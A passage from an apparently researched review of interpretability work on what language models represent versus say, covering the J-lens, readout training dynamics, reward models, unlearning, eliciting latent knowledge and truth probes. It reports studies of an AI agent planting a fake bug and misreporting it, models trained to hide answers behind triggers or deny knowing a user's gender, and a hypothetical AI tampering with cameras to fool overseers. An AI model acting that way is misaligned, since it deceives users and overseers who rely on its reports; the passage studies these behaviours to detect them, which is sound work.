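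A further experiment separated what a model represents from what it has labeled. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens's ranking, but a programming-language probe that used only information outside the J-space barely moved. Actual Python code did move the probe. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly moved a tense probe but left the word "past" far down the lens's ranking.

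Naming a concept and avoiding it depend on the J-space differently. The researchers described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" early in the middle layers barely affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to write "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks.

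### What happens when the J-space is removed?

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing most of the J-space content at once. At every position in a band of layers, they removed the state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the components for the ten tokens the unaltered model was most likely to write next, so that the test would target reasoning rather than output.

Even with the widest band of layers, performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and performance on translation, summaries, sonnets, analogies, simple ciphers and trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

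Performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the text holding the intermediate results, so the model needs to keep fewer of them in its hidden states.

In ordinary documents, the altered model remained fluent but made more generic predictions. For instance, it no longer inferred from context the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

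The boundary between the surviving tasks, which the researchers describe as automatic, and the impaired ones, which they describe as flexible, isn't entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. Yet performance on trivia was impaired, while performance on multiple-choice questions, which also test facts, was not, possibly because the prompt includes the correct answer and the model only has to recognize it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

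### What the lens can't name

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black". To handle longer words, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states at the end of passages that led up to a given word, then adjusted the result to distinguish that word from others. Swapping the resulting vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" could not do this.

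The ordinary J-lens got sharply worse at finding unwritten concepts as their names got longer, while the new method didn't. Some of what counts as "outside the J-space" may therefore be content that the model can report and reason with but has no single token for. But the new method sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

A list of tokens also omits the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in the lens without any indication that the eight legs belong to the spider.

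The lens finds concepts by their average effect on future words, so it would miss a representation that the model uses for reasoning but that has no consistent effect on the words it writes. The experiments compare different parts of named concepts, so they can't establish that all flexible reasoning uses named concepts. The researchers also used the lens to look for hidden intentions in safety audits, but because of these limits they don't claim that it would catch every plan.

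The J-space accounts for a small share of the variance. This is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, and a small component of the state can have a large effect. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variance.

### The comparison with the brain's workspace

Gurnee's group took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, many specialized systems in the brain work in parallel, and a small shared channel broadcasts selected information to all of them for use in speech and reasoning. Neuroscientists proposed the theory to explain consciousness, but Gurnee's group takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

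Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed drafts of the paper with one of its authors and then wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They see close parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its strong connections to the rest of the network and the use of one representation for many tasks. They were especially impressed that the J-space emerged without anyone designing it.

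Dehaene and Naccache also doubted that the first draft had demonstrated "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. In response to such questions, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the state followed the mixture smoothly. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. The same pattern appeared in the full hidden state, so it doesn't depend on how the J-lens works. Dehaene and Naccache consider the new results a sign that the model's capacity is limited, though not necessarily in the same way as people's.

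The largest difference they see is that the brain keeps information active through loops, while a transformer passes it through each layer only once per token. The transformer partly makes up for this because successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation, and the tokens it writes become input for later steps.

One proposed test of the J-space adapts tasks that require people to hold information across a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word in a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when there was a gap, but not when the two words were adjacent.

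### Do the results hold in open models?

The evidence from open models is mixed. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study using Qwen 3.6 27B and a J-lens averaged over 25 texts. Swaps changed which item the model named, but only weakly. Both reading and changing concepts worked in tests with several languages and in tests with misspelled words. Tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to errors in the replication or a weaker model.

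The result for two-step questions matters most for the claim about reasoning. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Qwen, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be similar enough that swapping one also weakly swaps the other. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, but still finds the evidence from Claude convincing because intermediate swaps were more effective there in the layers that matter. The Qwen test, however, doesn't show that the model first identified France and then looked up its capital.

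The replication also found concepts that an English vocabulary would miss. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these ranked high in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and crossword clues. Pushing the states away from those tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The researchers treat the finding as preliminary because removing the tokens' vectors had little effect and they chose the test prompts by hand.

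The LessWrong post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly changed this. Too little data is probably not the reason, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only about ten texts for the J-lens to beat the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is much smaller and older, so it may do too little multi-step reasoning to have a comparable J-space. The method may also work less well on some models, and the GPT-2 result can't distinguish these explanations.

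## Can training or fine-tuning bring unused information to the output?

Training sets the rows of the unembedding, so further training can change which information they pass to the output. When Garcia retrained nine digit rows, a count that the original rows had mostly failed to pass on began to affect the answer. Similarly, early in pretraining, the hidden states contain information that the model's outputs don't yet express. Fine-tuning can also bring back facts that developers trained a model to stop giving, sometimes even when a probe no longer finds them in the hidden states.

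### Grammar in the states before grammar in the output

After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this choice develops in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved throughout training).

Between two checkpoints, a token's logit w · h changes by

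Δℓ = w · Δh + Δw · h + Δw · Δh.

A model may therefore start to prefer "are" because its states changed, its rows changed, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers trained linear probes to test whether the states distinguished singular from plural subjects. They also applied the unembedding from one checkpoint to the states from another.

In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, about 0.4% into training, while the model's choice between the verbs was still at chance. A probe that saw only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the information came from the states. None of the unembeddings from intermediate checkpoints could pick the right verb from these states either. The states therefore probably had to change too, since a slow readout can't fully explain the delay.

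By step 1,000, a later readout did help. With its own unembedding, Pythia-1B chose the right verb in 80.0% of test sentences. With the unembedding from the end of training applied to the same states, it chose the right verb in 92.5%. But when the researchers rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation doesn't change how the rows relate to one another, so the gain came from the directions the rows pointed in. The early states already separated singular from plural along the direction in which the final rows for the two verbs differ.

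Ordinary text gives stronger evidence that the readout lags. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, applying the unembedding from step 1,000 to states from step 256 lowered prediction error by 1.50 nats, which makes the correct token about 4.5 times as probable on average. Later readouts kept their advantage after rotation. For states from step 512, the improvement was only 0.15 nats.

The unembedding changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, in all three Pythia models studied. Researchers found this window by describing each row of the unembedding at every checkpoint as a combination of a few learned directions, then measuring when those directions grew, shrank and turned the most. Around the same time, the rows began to group words by meaning. In Pythia-160M, probes trained only on the rows tested for 35 broad categories, such as nouns for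 animals. Their median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over the course of training, and 33 categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. OLMo-2-7B, from another developer, changed most 1% to 3% of the way through its main training phase, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

To test whether it matters how fast the readout learns, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters. Three of them differed only in the unembedding's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

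| Learning rate of the unembedding | Median step at which its learned directions peaked | Step by which the outputs caught up with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 1,024 |

The last column concerns whether the next token was common or rare. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. So a faster readout brought information to the output sooner but barely changed the final loss.

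The researchers trained only one model per setting, and the unembedding held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the learning rate also changed the hidden states, since they train together with the unembedding. Still, when a skill first appears in a model's outputs early in training, the timing may reflect when the readout became able to express the skill rather than when the model acquired it.

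### How the error signal returns through the unembedding

During training, information also passes through the unembedding in the opposite direction. For each prediction, the error signal e has one number per token, which is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token was the right one. To work out how the hidden state should change, training multiplies this signal by the transposed unembedding:

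g = Wᵀe.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 128,256 numbers into 4,096. Different errors can cancel on the way, just as different states can give the same logits.

The earlier example with four tokens and two coordinates shows an extreme case. Its rows were A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2), C = (−1, −2) and D = (0.5, 0). The state (0.23, 0) gives A a probability of 37%, B and C 18.5% each, and D 26%. If D is the right token, the error signal is (0.37, 0.185, 0.185, −0.74), and the first coordinate of g is

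2 × 0.37 − 0.185 − 0.185 − 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.

The second coordinate is also zero, so the layers below the unembedding get no training signal, even though the model gave the right token a probability of only 26%.

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi measured this cancellation in models from five families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. The part of the error signal that cancelled had 95% to 99% of the signal's length. The cancelled and surviving parts are perpendicular, so the surviving part had about 14% to 31% of the length (√(1 − 0.99²) to √(1 − 0.95²)), rather than the 1% to 5% that subtraction would give.

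Godey and Artzi argue that this compression makes training much less efficient. They trained eight models with the same layers and about 2 billion parameters, but passed each model's output through an extra step with between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times as fast. Even doubling the dimensions from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

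SpamLang is an invented language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent the solution. A model with 576 dimensions learned the language easily when it had 1,024 symbols, but failed to learn it properly with 131,072 symbols at any learning rate tested.

### Does the compression cost anything?

In the four-token example, the hidden state received no signal because D's probability was already as high as those rows allow. In general, g is the exact gradient of the error with respect to the hidden state, so it omits no information about how to change the state to reduce the error given the current rows.

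The part of the error signal that cancels still trains the unembedding. Each row changes in proportion to its token's error times the state, so D's row grows and A's shrinks. If this continues, D's row leaves the triangle that kept D from ranking first.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, removed the cancelled part from the unembedding's own updates. This raised a small model's loss from 2.26 to 2.89, so ordinary training does use that part.

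Murugan also pointed out that a narrower output step restricts the predictions as well as the error signal. In a model with 96 dimensions, halving only the number of directions in the returning signal raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the width of the output step itself raised it by 0.180. The rank limit on predictions may therefore have hurt the narrow models in the original experiment more than poor feedback did. However, Murugan's largest model had about 2.3 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Godey and Artzi's, so the proportions could differ at full scale.

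The SpamLang result may also come from having too few independent texts per symbol. With 131,072 symbols and texts of 64 tokens, 41 million training tokens contain only about five texts per symbol. In a related task, Murugan kept the number of training tokens fixed and varied the number of independent texts. A simple model got every answer right when each token was its own text, but 27% right when each text repeated one symbol 64 times. In another test, increasing the number of possible outputs from 256 to 4,096 did no harm as long as the new outputs were never correct.

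Godey and Artzi later added a copying component to their models that gives the error signal a second path back to the earlier layers. It selects from earlier positions in the text, and there are far fewer of these than tokens in the vocabulary, so less of its error signal cancels. With this component, models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 to 2 times as fast. Most of the benefit disappeared when they kept the component but blocked its error signal from reaching the earlier layers. Models that read single bytes, and so have fewer possible outputs than hidden dimensions, didn't benefit at all.

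Both controls are consistent with a gradient bottleneck. But blocking the signal also stops the earlier layers from learning to support copying, which could remove the benefit for a different reason. The new models also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size, but this is weak evidence because the right answer is always a copy of the previous token. The compression is certain, but how much it slows the training of large models is still unclear.

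### The same states, scored in two ways

Reward models show how much the choice of readout can affect what a model learns from the same data. An explicit reward model adds a new row u and scores an answer by u · h, where h is the hidden state at the end of the answer. An implicit reward model keeps the unembedding and computes the score from the probabilities it gives:

r = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

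Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before the training, and β is a constant.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same preferences. In one experiment, both kinds learned to rank four answers that agreed with a statement above four that disagreed, and they did so perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still made no errors, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models almost always reversed the preference on the new wordings.

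One-word answers show why wording matters. Suppose the training data marks "Yes" as preferred to "No". The difference between their log-probabilities is (w_Yes − w_No) · h, so if the hidden states stay fixed, training the implicit model changes only the rows w_Yes and w_No. The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same, so the difference between their scores does too. In the explicit model, training moves u towards the state after "Yes" and away from the state after "No". If the state after "Sure" resembles the state after "Yes", the score of "Sure" also rises.

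In longer answers, training the implicit model on one wording can make a paraphrase less probable, because making one word more probable takes probability from other words that would fit in the same place, including its synonyms.

With real preference data, the differences were smaller and didn't always favor the explicit models. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

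| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues do not settle why the implicit models did better on math and code after training on chat. Their theory holds the hidden states fixed, but in all these experiments they trained the whole network, so the two kinds of model started with the same hidden states, which then changed during training.

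In another of their experiments, information affected the models' probabilities but never appeared in their text. They trained implicit reward models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models scored correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases but never generated a correct route. The score depends on how much a route's probability has changed, so a correct route can score well and still be far too improbable to appear.

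### Does unlearning erase knowledge or hide it?

Developers sometimes want to keep information, such as private facts or dangerous knowledge, from reaching the output. In unlearning, they train a model to stop revealing this information while trying to preserve its other abilities. Ideally, the model then behaves like one that never saw the information.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) looked for the unwanted answers in the hidden states. The test gives the model a multiple-choice question and takes the hidden state at the end of each option. It picks the option whose hidden state is furthest along a direction that separates right from wrong options in questions the model can answer.

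The test still found answers that models were merely concealing. It picked the right option 85% of the time in a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 93% of the time in one that needed a password. On questions the models didn't know the answers to, it was right about 30% of the time.

Unlearning had a different effect. RMU, a method that disrupts the hidden states for the unwanted topic, reduced the test's accuracy in Gemma-2-9B from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, RMU and another method reduced it from 85% to 36% and 38%. In zephyr-7b-beta, accuracy fell from 91% to 46% and 51%, so some of the information was probably still readable.

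These results are evidence against the idea that unlearning only hides answers at the last step. But the test uses a single direction, so it could miss information stored in another form. More importantly, a fact can be absent from the hidden states but still present in the weights. Suppose a network recalls a fact by multiplying a stored number, a = 5, by a gate, b = 1. If unlearning sets b to 0, the result is 0 and no probe on later states can find the fact, even though a is still 5. If the network uses the same gate for other facts, training on those facts may raise b again and restore this one.

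Fine-tuning does seem to do something like this. As *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) recounts, Hu, Łucki, Yoon and their respective colleagues found that fine-tuning language models can restore forgotten answers even when the data contains none of them. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten facts and found that other forgotten facts came back too. The new data didn't contain the facts that returned, so the models must have kept some trace of them. Dingeto doesn't dispute that light fine-tuning can recover part of what the test no longer finds.

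Researchers need a control when the new training might teach the answers or make them easier to guess. The best control is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted information and then fine-tuned the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes this comparison using harmless data that doesn't contain the forgotten content and finds that the unlearned model tends to recover that content. It attributes the recovery to similar sentence structure in the new data and the forgotten text.

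In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the fine-tuning data contained the forgotten material, so any model could learn it again. Llama 2 models treated with any of three common unlearning methods regained it quickly, while the retrained model was the slowest to learn it. This difference suggests that the unlearned models had kept some information about the material.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one concept from small networks and then trained them on unrelated concepts. The erased concept returned, and the weights had moved almost entirely along the line of the change that erased it. The new training had mostly undone the erasure, as in the example with the gate.

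*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for language models. Unlearning may make a model less likely to write completions that contain the knowledge, without changing the content of those completions. Training on related text can then make the model more likely to write them again. The theory covers only facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, because its assumptions don't hold for pretraining.

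Models can also reveal unlearned facts without being given new knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and recovered facts from the resulting models even with direct questions. Questions that required several steps of reasoning recovered more facts in most of the models. A model may therefore fail every direct question about a fact and still use it to work out something else.

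Recovery isn't always complete. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retraining the models raised their accuracy but never to the original level. The shortfall was larger when the researchers removed 30% to 50% of the knowledge than when they removed less. Heavier unlearning may have erased more, or it may have damaged the models' ability to learn.

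### Training what a model would say

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in situations where that behavior wasn't trained directly. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of words it might say, training what it would say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. They tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

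The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks, stopped each at a random point, and asked the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. To produce the answers for training, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to write these reflections without being given the principles. They trained it only on the words of the reflection, not on how it carried out the task.

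Training on a later reflection can still change how the model processes the task, because errors at the reflection's tokens also shape the hidden states at earlier positions. These changes make the reflection easier to write.

In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. The model had to write a progress report, and another model scored it from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other test used 100 role-plays in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user. A score of 0 meant refusing and telling the user about the instructions, and 1 meant following them.

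| Average score (lower is more honest) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| The same, with ethics-related J-lens vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Following deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The same, with ethics-related J-lens vectors removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The improvement alone doesn't show that the method works through the J-space, since training on thousands of paragraphs about honesty might make a model more honest by some other mechanism. After training, however, the J-lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often as the model read the test prompts. The researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words (176 in the bug test and 63 in the role-plays) from the hidden states.

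In the bug test, removing the vectors erased nearly all of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, which is good evidence that the new J-space content caused the improvement. The role-play results are less clear. Removing the vectors made both models more deceptive, and the trained model still scored 0.25 points lower than the original, compared with 0.33 points lower before the removal. Most of the improvement there must have come from other changes, either in J-space content outside the researchers' word list or in something the lens doesn't show.

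## What does a model know if it never acts on the knowledge?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answer and could check whether a model's hidden states contained it. People who oversee a more capable model may not know the answer and need to learn it from the model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report the information it holds internally when nobody can check the reports. Their reason for thinking the model holds this information is that the model uses it. It is much harder to say what a model knows if it never uses the information.

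### The diamond and the reporter

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A trained model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Some plans might tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its internal states must contain some information about it.

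One remedy is to train a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples come from simple situations where people can be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these examples:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own information about the diamond into an answer.
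- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer.

People's beliefs are correct in the training examples, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers there. They differ only when a plan fools people. If the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, and the simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel some training examples, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

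Christiano and colleagues argue only that the examples don't rule out the simulator, not that training would produce it. The translator's task may also be difficult, because a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault or in a thief's bag, while the predictor might represent only what is at each point in space. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too.

Now suppose the predictor's states also reveal the thief's height, but no prediction ever depends on it. Accurate predictions would not be evidence that the states contain this information, and training would not correct it if it became wrong. The only evidence would be that someone can recover the height from the states. Whether this is enough to say that the predictor represents the height depends on what "represent" means.

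### Two views of representation

On one view, a state represents whatever a reader can recover from it. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define this precisely. If h is a state and π is a readout procedure, then

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s.

It doesn't matter what caused the state or whether the rest of the network responds to it.

On the other view, a state represents something only if it plays a role in behavior. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this view to philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can acquire this function through evolution or learning.

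Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a view between these two, on which a state must hold information that the system could use. For example, retinal signals contain an object's identity, but the brain has to process them extensively before a simple decoder could extract it. They don't choose between the views, since each suits different research.

A theory of representation should allow for mistakes, such as taking a rope for a snake. Mistakes would be hard to define if representing something only meant correlating with it. Baker and colleagues give the example of glasses that swap left and right. The wearer's visual system contains as much information about an object's position as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side.

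Onoo and colleagues identify misrepresentation by comparing a readout of the internal state with the truth. Suppose a person sees a rope and reports a snake. If the readout is the person's report, the state represents a snake and therefore misrepresents the rope. But a decoder trained on the person's brain activity might return "rope" from the same state. Similarly, when a probe recovers 3 from a model that outputs 5, the state represents 3 under the probe and 5 under the output. This account is consistent, but it doesn't settle which number the model takes to be right.

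On the functional view, the state represents a snake if its job is to make the person avoid snakes. That job is hard to identify. Ropes also trigger the state, so one could say that it represents "snake or rope" and is never wrong. Philosophers call this objection the disjunction problem. The job is especially unclear in language models, because training rewards them for predicting false text as well as true text. A state that never affects anything has no job, so on this view it is neither right nor wrong.

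The two views also differ about probes that do their own computation. If a state holds the numbers 17 and 24 and a probe multiplies them, the state represents 408 under that readout, even if the model never multiplies anything. By the same reasoning, a state that stores a question also represents its answer if the readout is powerful enough.

Onoo and colleagues passed images through a network called VGG19 and added noise to its features until their correlation with the original features was only 0.3. They then used a powerful readout, a search for an image whose features best matched the noisy ones. For lower and middle layers, the image they found still had a correlation above 0.9 with the original. This shows that the features store the image very redundantly, but not that the network could use the noisy features, because the search runs the network many times and does work that no later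 layer does.

The functional view avoids this problem because it counts only information the model itself uses. But a state that does nothing in one prompt may matter in another, so whether a model knows something under this view depends on which situations a researcher has examined. A precise claim that a model knows something should therefore name the reader that recovers the information and the contexts in which the model uses it.

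### Four places for unstated information

The two qualifications separate four cases that people often describe in the same way, by saying that a model knows more than it states.

| Case | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the information by another route | The predictor uses the tampering to predict the video, but a human simulator doesn't report it | Changing the information changes the current output, though not the answer to a direct question |
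| The model doesn't use it here but does in other contexts | A model denies knowing a user's gender but uses it when translating | Changing it has no effect in this prompt but has one in another |
| The model uses it nowhere, but a simple probe decodes it | In the toy network that copies a number, one unit holds the number but has an output weight of zero | The probe passes its controls, and no change to the information affects any output |
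| Only a powerful decoder can recover it | The product 408, in a state that holds only 17 and 24 | Simple probes fail, and a reader that does its own computing succeeds |

The translation example comes from *Did you lie?* (2026), in which Cooney, Africa and Irving trained language models to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One model used the feminine form "contente" when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information.

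The researchers also tested whether the models had learned more than a set of fixed replies. They wrote new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly, and the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78% of them. This is good evidence for the second case, although they looked at behavior and didn't change the hidden states.

The third case is easy to build into a toy network but almost impossible to establish in a language model, because one would have to show that the information has no effect in any text. BERT's information about phrase boundaries seemed unused until researchers hid the word the model had to predict. Some information that seems unused in published experiments probably belongs to the second case.

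### Searching for truth without labels

A normal truth probe needs training examples with known answers, which an overseer may not have for the hardest questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

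CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It subtracts the average state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

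The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. When p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. About half of this gain didn't require hidden states. When Burns and colleagues shifted the threshold between the two answers so that a model gave each equally often, the accuracy of the models' own answers rose to 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

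They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS was still 83.8% accurate on the same model. It seemed to be what an overseer would want, a method that finds the truth even when the model's output is false.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection to truth. A probe can minimize it by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "banana". If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the word is present, and the reverse when it is absent, both terms of the loss are exactly zero, so no truth probe can achieve a lower loss.

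The problem also arose in practice. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS was then no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, averaged over training runs, and many of its probes separated the two words perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

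A probe that learns Alice's opinion resembles the human simulator because both can satisfy their training objective perfectly by giving what someone believes. The prompt encouraged the model to agree with Alice, so this test is harsher than ordinary use. But in a milder version, where the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the affected topic. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

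*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) distinguishes a model from the characters it plays by defining the model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers check consistency by sampling five responses. The definition gives probes a definite target when the model plays a character who disagrees, but it excludes any knowledge that the assistant never states.

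### Errors and facts that models recognize

Probes trained with labels have produced stronger results. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer was correct. The predictions were most accurate when the probe read the hidden states at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, the AUC (the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one) was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token. The best method based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

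They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little when the model was already mostly right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of questions where the model usually gave wrong answers or did not consistently give one answer.

However, the probes transferred poorly. When tested on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on, a probe rarely did better than a method that used only the logits. So an overseer can't assume that a probe trained on questions with known answers will work on questions whose answers are unknown. A probe may also detect that the model is unsure of an answer, which doesn't mean the model knows the right one.

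Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to exclude this explanation by comparing answers to the same question. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and scored a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. The ranking used either the model's output probabilities or a probe on its hidden states. They defined hidden knowledge as the amount by which the probe's score exceeded the best score from the outputs.

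For instance, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true and scoring by its probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

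The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs, across about 1,700 questions and three models. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Many of the right answers the probe could recognize were therefore of no practical use, because the model never generated them.

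The probe read states that the model computed after seeing both the question and the candidate answer. The results therefore show that the model can recognize an answer, but not that its states contained the answer when it tried to produce one. Dingeto's test for concealed answers has the same limit because it also supplies the candidates. Both methods give evidence that a model holds a fact, but neither shows what keeps the fact out of its answers.

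### How much is really hidden?

Later work suggests that less is hidden from the outputs than the probing results imply. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had one change that made them wrong. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

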